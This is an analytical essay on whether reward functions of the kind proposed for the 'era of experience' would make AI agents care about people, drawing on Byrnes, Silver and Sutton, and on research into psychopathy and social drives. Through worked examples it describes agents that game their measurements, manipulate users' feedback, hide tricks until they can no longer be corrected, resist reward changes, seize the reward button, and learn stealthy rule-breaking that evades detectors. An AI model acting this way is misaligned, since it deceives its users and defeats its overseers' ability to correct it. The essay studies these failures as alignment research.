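Byrnes agrees that the rewards may be simple. He guesses that the part of the human reward function behind compassion and following norms would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code. The disagreement is therefore about which simple rewards are involved. If food, warmth and pain are enough when a child grows up among people, the third premise is doubtful. If some of the rewards respond to other people's feelings, Pope and Belrose give good reason to think programmers could succeed, but they would still have to find those rewards.

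### People who understand but aren't moved

Psychopathy offers a rough test, because people with psychopathic traits grow up hearing the same stories and seeing the same acts of kindness as everyone else. Many understand other people well enough to charm and deceive them, but other people's suffering has little effect on what they do.

James Blair and colleagues (1997) showed pictures to prisoners with and without psychopathy and measured their skin conductance, which rises when sweat glands respond to something emotional. The psychopathic prisoners responded less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as strongly to threatening pictures. Their weaker response to distress therefore wasn't just a general lack of emotion.

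In a later brain-scanning study by Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013), offenders with psychopathy watched films of hands touching each other in loving or painful ways. At first, brain regions involved in feeling such touches firsthand responded less in the offenders than in other people. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders seemed able to simulate another person's feelings but less inclined to do so unprompted. This fits Byrnes's view that people can have the ability without the motive.

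Millidge interprets psychopathy differently. People with the condition are often also impulsive, have shallow emotions and struggle to learn from punishment, and their amygdala (a region involved in emotional learning) tends to be less active. If their brains learn poor estimates of reward in general, those estimates may also fail to generalise from their own pain to other people's. Byrnes would instead suspect weak social drives. Finding a group of people who learned normally from reward and punishment but didn't care about others would support Byrnes's explanation. Psychopaths are popularly imagined this way, but Millidge doubts that the image is accurate.

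Both explanations imply that understanding people isn't enough to make someone care about them. Byrnes also argues that trying to teach psychopaths empathy may only make them better at faking it. His evidence is an anecdote from Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test* about a man who learned to pretend from talks about empathy. Byrnes adds that appeals to self-interest, especially the wish to stay out of prison, can make some of the most destructive psychopaths less dangerous.

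The comparison between a person with psychopathy and a machine is limited. The person has human drives, and some of these, such as a taste for thrills or domination, could make them more dangerous than an indifferent planner. But their impulsiveness can get them caught. A capable AI might have no wish to dominate anyone and still be far better at waiting for the right moment. Prison deters people because they have one body and a limited number of years to lose, but an AI that could copy itself to another computer might not have either limit.

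## Would the rewards proposed for the "era of experience" make an agent safe?

If a brain-like learner won't pick up concern from the people around it, its designers have to build that concern into the reward function or find a reward that is safe without it. Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) sketches a reward of the second kind. Their agent would maximise measurements such as a heart rate or an exam result, and the user's reactions would determine which measurements count. Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from its own experience, but in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that this reward would produce an agent that cooperates only as long as it benefits from cooperating.

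### Why leave human data behind?

Silver and Sutton think human data is running out. Developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and a theorem that nobody has proved isn't in the data. An agent's own experience has no such limit. DeepMind's program AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs, which mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated another hundred million by reinforcement learning, with a proof checker to verify its attempts, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

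They also want agents to learn over much longer periods. The chatbots they describe answer a question and carry little or nothing over to the next conversation. A health agent could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and give advice that helps only much later.

Human judges also limit what an agent can learn. In RLHF, people reward an answer because it looks good to them, before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement. An expert who judges cake recipes by reading them may mark down a strange one that would have tasted good, so the agent doesn't learn to suggest it. A grounded reward comes from the results of an action, such as how the cake tastes to the person who eats it. Other grounded signals include profit, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels.

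### The fitness example, worked through

An agent that maximised only one of these signals would make a poor general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a single number as the reward. If the user asks the agent to improve their fitness, the network might combine their heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The agent maximises the combined signals at the lower level, while at the upper level a second learning process uses the user's feedback to change how the network combines them, so as to increase the user's satisfaction.

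Silver and Sutton give no formula, but a simple one shows how this could work. Suppose the agent earns one point for each beat per minute that the user's resting heart rate falls, each extra hour of sleep a night, and each extra thousand steps a day. A plan of long evening walks lowers the heart rate by 4 beats and adds 8,000 steps, but the user sleeps an hour less, so the plan earns 4 − 1 + 8 = 11 points. A gentler plan lowers the heart rate by 3 beats and adds half an hour of sleep and 3,000 steps. It earns only 6.5 points, so at the lower level the agent chooses the long walks.

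The user is soon exhausted and rates the walks 3 out of 10. They rate a week on the gentler plan 8 out of 10. The upper-level learning process then changes the weights until the gentler plan earns more reward than the walks. If an hour of sleep counts for 4 points and a thousand steps for half a point, the walks earn 4 − 4 + 4 = 4 points and the gentler plan earns 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5. The agent switches to the gentler plan, so two ratings have changed what it does every day afterwards. This is why Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning.

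Silver and Sutton don't think these rewards make everything safe. They write that an agent that acts alone for long periods gives people fewer chances to step in, and that one that has moved away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. But they also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change it. Users could also correct a bad reward gradually, so that an agent with the goal of making paperclips would get a new goal long before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise those goals when somebody exploits them, and add that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Finally, because real experiments such as drug trials take time, the need for physical experience might slow down an AI that was improving itself.

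### Gaming the measurements

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning a high reward in a way the designer didn't want. Byrnes mentions a boat in the video game Coast Runners that earned points by going round in circles, on fire, instead of finishing the race. He thinks the fitness agent would find similar tricks. If the reward counts the steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts hours of sleep, the agent can drug the user. It could even force the user to exercise forever by threatening to kill them. An agent trying to improve someone's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

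The table adds two of these tricks to the example. Shaking the tracker adds 30,000 recorded steps and the drug adds three hours of sleep, and neither changes anything else. The third column of points applies if the user discovers the paint shaker and the network stops counting steps.

| Plan | Points with the first weights | Points after the user's ratings | Points once steps no longer count |
|---|---|---|---|
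| Long evening walks | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Gentler plan | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Drugging the user | 3 | 12 | 12 |

The upper level corrects the long walks, as Silver and Sutton intend. But it also makes sleep more valuable, which makes drugging the user more attractive. Once steps no longer count, drugging the user earns the most reward of any plan in the table.

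Better weights wouldn't solve this if the agent could alter the readings. Suppose it made the heart rate, sleep and steps all look better than they would under the gentler plan. Every term in the sum would then be larger for the faked readings, so no set of positive weights could give the gentler plan a higher reward. A neural network can do more than add up weighted terms, and might learn to reject readings that look too good. But the agent could then fake readings identical to those from honest success, and a network that receives only the readings would have to give both the same reward. To tell them apart, it would need information that the agent can't fake.

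Byrnes makes a broader version of this argument. He pictures the upper level as a small learner with two buttons, "good" and "bad", that sets the weights on a hundred inputs such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. He admits that the chapter is vague and that he may have misread it. He calls the set of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every possible combination would make a powerful agent dangerous, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

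His examples don't prove his claim that every combination is bad, since Silver and Sutton's network could also take in the user's conversations and other evidence of how the user is doing. But the agent might learn to manipulate each new kind of evidence, and Silver and Sutton don't explain how to prevent that.

### Gaming the user's satisfaction

The user can complain, and nobody would be satisfied with a drugged sleep or a stolen tracker. Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that a system that understood people's distress would change its mix of goals as soon as it started making too many paperclips. He thought such a system might be "more adaptive and therefore safer than what we have today", but added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

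Byrnes replies that an agent can also game a reward based on satisfaction. If the reward depends on the user's feedback, the agent can get more reward by forcing the user to give good feedback. If it depends on signs of happiness, the agent can change people so that they show more of those signs.

A fitness agent wouldn't need to go that far. It could show the user an encouraging graph of the steps from the shaken tracker, and the user might feel fitter and give it 9 out of 10. Grounded feedback helps where people can feel the result. Someone who has slept badly for a week knows it, whatever the graph shows, whereas an expert who only read the exercise plan might never find out. But people can't feel whether their arteries are healthier, or whether their savings are invested honestly.

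The agent has a reason to influence the user even if satisfaction isn't directly part of its reward. In the example, a complaint about the paint shaker would cut its daily reward from 15 points to whatever it could get under the new weights, so an agent that plans ahead would have an incentive to prevent the complaint. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that one could also treat the user's feedback as the agent's overall objective, with the measured signals as a means of increasing it. In that version, inflating any rating would directly advance the agent's objective.

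### A goal that differs from the reward

Even a perfect reward function might not give an agent the goal its designers wanted. Training keeps the agent's value function close to the real reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that fits its past rewards but not the real reward in new situations.

Byrnes thinks the clearest examples are human, such as people who refuse an addictive drug for fear of getting hooked. Since they never take the drug, its reward never changes their estimate of its value. An alcoholic may go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the high. Byrnes describes this as editing one's own reward function to agree with one's value function.

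Most of us think these people are being sensible. Byrnes asks us to consider the case from the position of a programmer who wrote the reward function and wanted the agent to pursue what it rewards. To that programmer, the agent has worked out how its reward would change its goals and has acted to prevent the change. A fitness agent that had come to value high step counts might similarly try to block its developers' plan to stop counting steps.

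An agent that keeps learning can correct ordinary mistakes of this kind. If it expects the user to enjoy a 5 a.m. run and the user hates it, the low reward changes its estimate for next time. Byrnes worries about plans that leave no chance for correction, such as the agent copying itself to another computer or rewriting the reward function. He accepts that specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation could in theory push an agent in opposite directions and cancel out, but he sees no reason to expect this.

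### When the agent expects a repair

Developers already deal with these problems by training an agent, watching what it does, switching it off if it does the wrong thing, changing the reward or the environment, and trying again. In the burning boat example, they could reward the agent for passing waypoints along the course. Byrnes calls this process the usual agent debugging loop and expects it to keep producing impressive and profitable agents for some time. He thinks it fails when an agent can plan well enough to foresee these corrections and prepare for them.

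The fitness example shows how that could happen. Suppose an agent adds up the reward it expects over the next 100 days, using the weights that followed the user's ratings, and knows only the gentler plan and the paint shaker. The gentler plan earns 6.5 points a day, or 650 in total. The paint shaker earns 15 points a day until the user discovers it. The agent then goes back to the gentler plan, which now earns only 5 points a day because steps no longer count.

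If the agent expects the user to discover the trick after 10 days, cheating earns it 150 + 450 = 600 points, so it stays honest. If it expects the trick to stay hidden for more than 15 days, it earns more by cheating, and if it can hide the paint shaker for all 100 days, it earns 1,500 points. Developers who tested the agent with an attentive user would see it behave honestly. They could fix every trick they found, but they would learn nothing from those fixes about the tricks the agent expected to hide.

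This matters for Silver and Sutton's hope for gradual correction. Their comparison with the goals people set for one another is reasonable for agents that are no better at hiding things than people are. Rewards that adapt quickly would also help, because in the example a user who always noticed within two weeks would keep the agent honest. But as Silver and Sutton say, an agent that acts on its own over long periods gives people fewer chances to notice. Correction therefore gets harder in the conditions where they want to use it. People may have much more time to spot trouble in drug research, where experiments are slow, than in work that an agent can do entirely on a computer.

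There might be warning signs, such as an agent trying and failing to hide something. Byrnes expects that developers would train away the visible behaviour, believe they had fixed the problem, and carry on.

One possible fix is to give the agent only short-term goals. An agent that cares only about the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to build up resources or prepare for a repair next month. Byrnes thinks this would work to some extent, but would also remove the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. He points out that Silver and Sutton hope agents will find effective strategies that people don't understand, while other DeepMind researchers, working on a method called MONA, want to prevent such strategies.

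### Would developers have to solve reward hacking anyway?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay was more hopeful. The commenter argued that AlphaZero could become superhuman because it is easy to make a board game that can't be hacked, whereas rewards for real work are harder to protect. If a million AI researchers were rewarded for how good their papers look, and learned to write convincing papers whose methods don't work, AI progress would stall until somebody found a real solution to reward hacking. The commenter concluded that developers might need to solve much of this problem to reach very high capability at all, and could then use the same tools to make AI safe.

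Byrnes answered that a button controlling the agent's reward would be enough. A person tells the agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only after the money is in the bank and the checks are complete. Nobody has to define good business practice in code, and the person can judge the result without understanding how the agent achieved it. The agent would have to learn from very infrequent rewards, but Byrnes expects any AI of human-level generality to be able to do that. He compares the method to giving the agent a few doses of an addictive drug and making it work for the next one. The method would make money until the agent became capable of seizing the button.

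The commenter objected that waiting for people to check results would slow everything down and lose most of the value of automation. The commenter also thought that if an agent could seize the button but didn't for a year, that would be good evidence that alignment was possible. Byrnes agreed with this second point, but he was describing an agent that hadn't seized the button because it couldn't. Developers might delay the seizure by keeping the button in a guarded underground bunker.

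Much of the disagreement was about how easily people can check work they couldn't do themselves. The commenter thought checking is usually much easier than doing the work. Byrnes thought this was true of money and umbrellas but not of alignment research. Experts in that field have argued for years without convincing one another, and an agent rewarded for persuading them would learn to be persuasive.

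Byrnes seems right that the commercial incentive to stop reward hacking covers only the failures that customers eventually notice. The commenter's argument still gives some hope, because it implies that very bad reward hacking would make an agent less useful and perhaps less dangerous. Another commenter pointed out that it matters when the patches for reward hacking fail. If they fail before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in better ones. In the worst case, the patches work until AI can speed up its own development but fail before it can do reliable alignment research.

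### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have both since helped found companies to build agents of this kind. Silver left Google DeepMind and now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, which Kahn (2026) describes in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* as the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The investors included Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026). By September the company had hired six senior people it calls cofounders, four of them former colleagues of Silver's at DeepMind. One of the new hires, Junhyuk Oh, will run its work on reinforcement learning.

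The company's plan goes further than the 2025 chapter, which allowed for some human data. Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia, which co-led the investment. Their *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* summarises the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They write that the system should discover everything for itself, from basic movements to language and the laws of physics. They cite AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games. Its Elo rating rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000, a gap at which the weaker player should win about one game in 1,800.

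That is impressive evidence that an agent can do without human examples in Go. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would do what people want elsewhere, because the rules of Go already define exactly what counts as winning. Neither Huang and Lin nor *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), by the other lead investor, Lightspeed, describes the reward that Ineffable's system will maximise. Lightspeed mentions engineering environments that return signals to the agent. Its discussion of safety rests on the character of the people in charge, especially Silver's record of thinking carefully about the effects of such systems. That would not satisfy Byrnes, who had urged Silver a year earlier to write down a reward function in pseudocode so that others could look for flaws.

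Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they want to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning from its own experience. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need updating. If this hypothesis is right, developers can't finish checking such an agent before they release it, since its goals might change along with its knowledge. Continual learning would also give users more chances to correct the agent, as Silver and Sutton hope, but only if the agent lets them.

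### Sutton on succession

Sutton also differs from Byrnes about what a good outcome would be. In his interview with Patel, he said that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed people as we are now. He argued that humanity has no single government or shared view that could prevent this, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could think of such AIs as their offspring and be proud of them.

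Some readers have taken this as a wish for human extinction. Sutton denies it, and Byrnes, who strongly disagrees with Sutton, doesn't think it accurate to call him omnicidal. As Byrnes understands him, Sutton thinks people must either build superintelligence quickly, even though humanity may well die out, or ban it forever under a worldwide dictatorship. Someone who preferred the first option could still regard extinction as a serious loss. Byrnes calls the choice a false one because people could also try to build AIs that care about them.

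In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether the threat people see in AIs is "a property of them" or something people project onto them, given that the AIs don't exist yet. That is a fair question for anyone who assumes that unfamiliar things must be hostile, but Byrnes bases his fear on reasoning about how such agents would learn, and Sutton reasons about future agents in the same way in his chapter with Silver. Sutton's argument for succession also concerns who will have power, not how they will use it. If more intelligent AIs are bound to take over, what they find rewarding matters even more.

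### Would an agent that never copied people be safer?

A system like Ineffable's might be safer than a language model because it would never have learned from human behaviour, and so would have no examples of fraud or blackmail to follow.

Silver's remark that adaptive systems might be safer than today's doesn't rely on this idea, and he and Sutton don't list it among the benefits. They do warn that imitation can pass on human errors. They write that an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. An agent has to test such ideas against the world to get beyond them.

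This works for physics because a false theory eventually makes a wrong prediction. It is much less clear that experience would correct a lack of concern for people, since an indifferent agent can still predict accurately. An agent can also learn to cheat without human examples, as the burning boat shows, and one that could talk to people might discover lying in the same way. Leaving out human data would also remove the good examples. In the wallet stories, the agent would lose the ninety finders who gave the wallet back as well as the ten who kept it.

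The hope is more reasonable for an agent that developers keep away from people. An agent that had only ever designed engines in a simulated workshop would know nothing about human weaknesses and might not know that anybody could switch it off, so it would have trouble deceiving its developers. But Huang and Lin hope that Ineffable's system will design medicines and computers, and the agents in Silver and Sutton's chapter live alongside their users for years. To do such work, an agent would have to learn a lot about people, and it would use that knowledge to pursue whatever its rewards had already taught it to value.

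## Which rewards make people care about others, and could a machine be given them?

If people are brain-like learners who are often kind to one another, a designer who understood their reward function could perhaps build a similar one into a machine. Byrnes has found it hardest to explain how an inborn reward could depend on what another person feels.

### How a fixed circuit could respond to a thought

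Unlike a circuit for shivering, which needs only a temperature signal, a circuit for pity has to respond to thoughts. If the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, the neurons that carry a particular thought differ from one person to the next. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) gives the example of hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you're cute. Hearing that Fang thinks so would feel quite different, yet the cortex builds both thoughts from much the same kinds of data, and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent Xiu. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem.

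Byrnes's solution starts with crude detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices and the way people walk. When one of them fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). Predictors that he calls Thought Assessors learn to anticipate the flag, so eventually the thought of an absent friend can switch it on too.

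These predictors feed into the reward function itself, which affects how long a motive lasts. They respond to the belief that a spider is nearby as well as to the sight of one, so you still get a real negative reward with your eyes shut, and you keep looking for a way out of the room. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, you would soon learn to feel better by closing your eyes.

The predictors also have to learn at the right moments. If a spider appears while you're daydreaming about Taylor Swift, your brain shouldn't learn to be afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces your attention onto the spider and lets the predictor learn only while you're attending to what you see.

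Byrnes then applies the same idea to feelings. When the flag comes on, your attention shifts away from your own body for a fraction of a second. The part of the cortex that represents feelings settles on a feeling that fits the person you're looking at, and a predictor that learned from your own feelings reads out the result. His example is Zoe, a tyrannical boss. One predictor has learned that meetings with Zoe make you tense. Another, which learned only from your own bodily sensations, responds when Zoe seems tense. Since the flag is on, the steering subsystem can treat this second response as information about somebody else.

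This would explain why experience doesn't wipe out empathy, which Byrnes thinks would happen if Millidge's theory were right. In the chocolate example, the value of seeing somebody else eat faded because the learner kept correcting it. If the brain stops learning at those moments, the value stays at its original 5 points.

Byrnes calls the detectors and predictors rock-solid, feels "pretty good" about the rest of the mechanism, and describes the particular drives he builds from it as speculative and oversimplified at best. He doesn't know which neurons carry the flag. He suggests finding them by locating a face detector in the brainstem, tracing where its signals go, and studying each destination in turn.

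### Four kinds of reward from one circuit

The main drive that Byrnes builds this way depends on two further signals. One records whether you see the other person as a friend or an enemy. The other is arousal, the jolt of alertness you feel when an encounter seems important. You find a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's pain unpleasant, and the reverse for an enemy. Arousal makes either reaction stronger.

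*Social drives 1* divides the resulting rewards into four, according to whether the other person is also thinking about you.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval reward: you want them to be pleased with you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

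Suppose your friend Mia twists her ankle and cries out. Her voice sets off a detector, you turn to look, and the flag comes on. Your cortex represents pain because that fits what you see, and the predictor that learned from your own injuries signals displeasure. Because Mia is a friend, you get a negative reward. Your value function has learned that such rewards stop when the other person feels better, so a plan to offer her your arm looks good. This sympathy reward doesn't require Mia to thank you or anyone else to notice.

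For norm-following, take the customer who got thirty pounds too much in change. Suppose that when she was younger, people she admired looked pleased with her whenever she was honest. Byrnes thinks such moments are powerful because someone who turns to face you sets off your detectors strongly and is usually thinking about you at that moment. In his account, you therefore learn to want their good opinion without needing a separate circuit for it.

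Nobody is watching the customer now, but she can imagine a friend finding out that she gave the money back, and the thought itself brings a small approval reward. Byrnes calls this pride. He guesses that people turn their attention to how they look to others about 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. *Reward Function Design* adds that pride rewards the customer for what she is doing and thinking at the time, so it doesn't directly encourage her to scheme for a later result.

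Approval reward can also go wrong. If her friends admired people who get away with things, the same circuit could make her proud of keeping the money. Approval reward can also lead people to flatter the powerful or hide their own mistakes. Byrnes thinks a norm may have very little influence on someone who is certain that nobody will ever find out they broke it, though he is confident of this only in the short term.

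If Byrnes is right that one circuit produces both sympathy and approval reward, people's experiences should determine the balance between them. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact should care more about approval than about other people's welfare. He expects to find this pattern in thrill-seekers and extraverts, though he says he hasn't checked.

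### How sympathy teaches people to look away

Byrnes gives no equation for the circuit, but his description suggests a simple one:

reward = friend setting × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

Let the friend setting run from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, and arousal from 0 to 1. Mia's pain counts as −8. With invented numbers, these are some of the ways you could respond to her:

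| Your response | Friend setting | Arousal | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and do nothing | +1 | 0.5 | −8 | −4 |
| Help her, which removes most of the pain | +1 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Persuade yourself that she is exaggerating | +1 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Come to see her as unimportant | +1 | 0.1 | −8 | −0.8 |
| Look away and think about something else | | | | 0 |
| Come to see her as an enemy | −1 | 0.5 | −8 | +4 |

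Sympathy reward gives people a reason to avoid feeling sympathy, because helping someone who is suffering is more rewarding than watching them, but looking away is more rewarding still and takes less effort. *Social drives 1* says people can also avoid sympathy by ceasing to see the sufferer as a person, for instance by concentrating on a deformity instead of the face, or by thinking of them as a machine that only acts as if it had desires. Byrnes gives indifference to the suffering of slaves as an example of the result.

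Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is approval reward. If imagining an admiring onlooker adds 2 points to helping Mia, helping is worth +1 and beats looking away. Anxiety can also force your attention back to her, and love and a general interest in people may help. Seeing her as an enemy would still earn more in the table, but people can't choose at will whether they see someone as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes suggests that they shift towards "friend" when someone keeps bringing them good things.

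This account explains a lot with one mechanism, including kindness and cruelty in the same person. But almost any reaction to suffering fits some combination of attention, arousal and the friend setting, so the theory won't be easy to test until somebody can measure those signals separately.

### Could ordinary learning produce norms?

Some psychologists think people are born with mental mechanisms specifically for norms. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich (2006) proposed that one such mechanism enables children to learn the rules of their community and makes them want to follow those rules for their own sake. Their examples include people who tip at restaurants they will never visit again.

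Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that people can acquire norms through general learning and culture. As in her theory of imitation, she thinks the inborn part is small. Evolution made people better at learning and remembering, more attentive to faces and voices, and more sensitive to social rewards, but none of this is specific to norms. Children later acquire explicit ideas about what people ought to do, and emotions such as guilt and shame, by talking with adults and other children.

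Heyes's example is a Victorian child who learned to stand up whenever an adult entered the room. At first the child did it for the smiles and attention. But the feeling of standing up occurred together with those rewards so often that it became rewarding itself, and the child no longer needed the smiles. Enforcing norms may start even more simply. Heyes suggests that when a puppet leaves out a step, children protest because they expected something else and so find the unfamiliar action unpleasant.

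Her best evidence is that people mix up what is common with what is right. When researchers told children aged four to thirteen that a group listened to one kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some said it wasn't allowed. A mechanism that dealt only with rules shouldn't respond to how common a behavior is. Selfless punishment is also rarer than laboratory games suggest. In more natural settings, people in Western countries seldom make a sacrifice to punish someone who has wronged a stranger unless somebody is watching, as the experimenter always is in a laboratory game.

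This evidence counts against Sripada and Stich more than against Byrnes. Byrnes doesn't propose an inborn store of rules either, and approval reward predicts the finding that people punish more when someone is watching. The sensitivity to social rewards that Heyes considers genetically inherited is close to what this report calls a social drive.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* goes further than Heyes and argues that approval and disapproval are ordinary reinforcers. They are useful because a scolded child can learn not to eat a poisonous mushroom without eating one first. The paper suggests that even the value of approval may be learned. A happy parent often brings food, warmth and gentle touch, while an angry one tends to make loud noises. A child could learn to value the parent's good mood in the same way as the taste of chocolate, and eventually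 value it for its own sake. The paper offers this as a possible explanation, and says that much of its argument would also work if the desire for approval were inborn.

The theories differ on how the tipping customer's motivation should change over a lifetime. If approval matters only because it once came with food and comfort, its influence should weaken in adults who no longer get those things from it. If Heyes's Victorian child is a good model, tipping has become rewarding in itself, but that reward should also fade unless something renews it. In Byrnes's theory, the reward can continue, because the brain supplies a little more each time the customer imagines an approving friend. These cases can rarely be told apart in real life, because adults who tip usually keep getting other benefits from being well thought of.

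Heyes proposes using child development to test whether norm-related abilities are inborn. If an ability appears before children have had enough experience to learn it, that is evidence that it is inborn. If it varies with what children have seen and heard, it more likely comes from learning or culture. This is a better test than asking whether norms appear early or in every society, because children everywhere get plenty of praise and scolding from infancy.

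Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, agrees with Heyes that culture shapes explicit thinking about norms. But in *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology* (2023), he finds her account of the automatic processes too minimal and gives emotion a more central role. Emotion is also where Byrnes differs most from Heyes, because his circuit needs an inborn response to other people's feelings as well as a general liking for smiles.

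### What mice and rats add

The clearest evidence for an inborn social drive comes from mice. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female sisters for up to five days and reunited them. The drive worked much like hunger. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent together afterwards, and an hour of company was enough to make up for five days without it.

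Liu and colleagues found two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that track the need for company. The "isolation" neurons were active when a mouse was alone, and the "reunion" neurons when it had company. When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. The mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, so the activity seems unpleasant. Suppressing the same neurons made isolated mice less eager for company. An earlier version of the paper reports that gentle touch activates the reunion neurons, which in turn inhibit the isolation neurons.

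This is good causal evidence for a social drive in the hypothalamus, where Byrnes would expect one. The strength of the drive also differed between strains of mice, which suggests genes affect it. But the drive is for company, and a mouse that wants to be touched needn't care whether the other mouse is happy or what it thinks of her. Byrnes treats loneliness as separate from the circuit behind sympathy and approval.

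Rats provide some evidence about concern for others. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed a trapped companion, but only if they were on friendly terms with that kind of rat. *Normative Processing Needs Multiple Levels of Explanation*, another reply to Heyes, reports that rodents avoid actions that harm others, but stop avoiding them when researchers inactivate the anterior cingulate cortex. That fits Byrnes's guess that the predictor of other people's feelings lies in the cingulate cortex or nearby. Other theories could explain this result too, and Byrnes admits that a rat might help simply because it finds another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

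### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

A programmer who wanted to copy this arrangement would have to depart from normal practice. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world. Examples include the score in a video game and the reward in RLHF, which comes from a network that reads the model's answer. The rewards in Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme also depend on outward results. Byrnes argues that such rewards teach a capable agent to avoid getting caught.

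Suppose an agent gains 10 points for breaking a rule and loses 20 if it is caught. If overseers catch 80 per cent of blatant violations, each is worth 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6 points on average. If they catch only 5 per cent of stealthy violations, each is worth 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9 points. Training therefore discourages blatant violations and encourages stealthy ones. Better overseers would help, but with these numbers the agent still gains on average from any violation they catch less than half the time.

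Developers could set traps by offering the agent fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing it when it takes them. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doubts that it would change what the agent wants. He compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gate open and a bus waiting outside, the prisoner will still get on the bus, because the punishments taught him which escapes fail. The analogy is persuasive for an agent that already wants to break the rules, as the prisoner always wanted to be free, but less persuasive for one that encounters the traps before it develops that desire. Byrnes would answer that no overseer is perfect, so the agent will get away with small violations from the start and learn to like them.

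Another hope is that "follow the rules" is simpler to learn than "follow the rules unless nobody can catch you". Byrnes replies that learning programs handle exceptions easily. A program that plays Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue.

A reader raised a stronger objection. People could start with a human overseer who isn't scheming, have that person help train a trustworthy assistant, and then have each assistant help oversee the next, slightly more capable one. Byrnes accepted this objection and revised his text, though he doubts the plan for other reasons.

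The alternative is a reward that depends on what the agent is thinking. In the example above, suppose the reward function could detect a plan to break the rule and subtracted 20 points whenever the agent adopted one. Both kinds of violation would then be worth −10, and the chance of getting caught would no longer matter.

Byrnes thinks human social drives work like this. In his thought experiment, pressing a button would get his spouse a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens, too far away for anyone ever to find out. He wouldn't press it, because thinking about the aliens would immediately feel bad, even though they may have no faces and communicate by gurgling. His brain learned what a person is from people who were physically present, and it doesn't unlearn this when he thinks about absent beings. An AI with a behaviourist reward function would lose no reward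 by pressing the button.

A programmer might imitate this by training a detector on the AI's internal activity in situations where people can check what the AI is doing, then freezing the detector in all other situations. Byrnes compares the brain's version to a rudimentary form of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. But as Mia's ankle shows, people learn to steer their thoughts away from anything that sets off an unpleasant sympathy reward, and an AI could learn to do the same. A deception detector might miss a plan to mislead a customer if the AI represented the plan as keeping the customer calm.

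A reward that depends on an agent's thoughts can still be unsafe. For example, programmers sometimes reward agents for curiosity, which depends on what the agent finds new, and Byrnes thinks this reward makes alignment harder.

### The state of reward function design

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes complained that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what to reward, and the rest covers how to maximise that reward. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from rewards much more than where the rewards come from.

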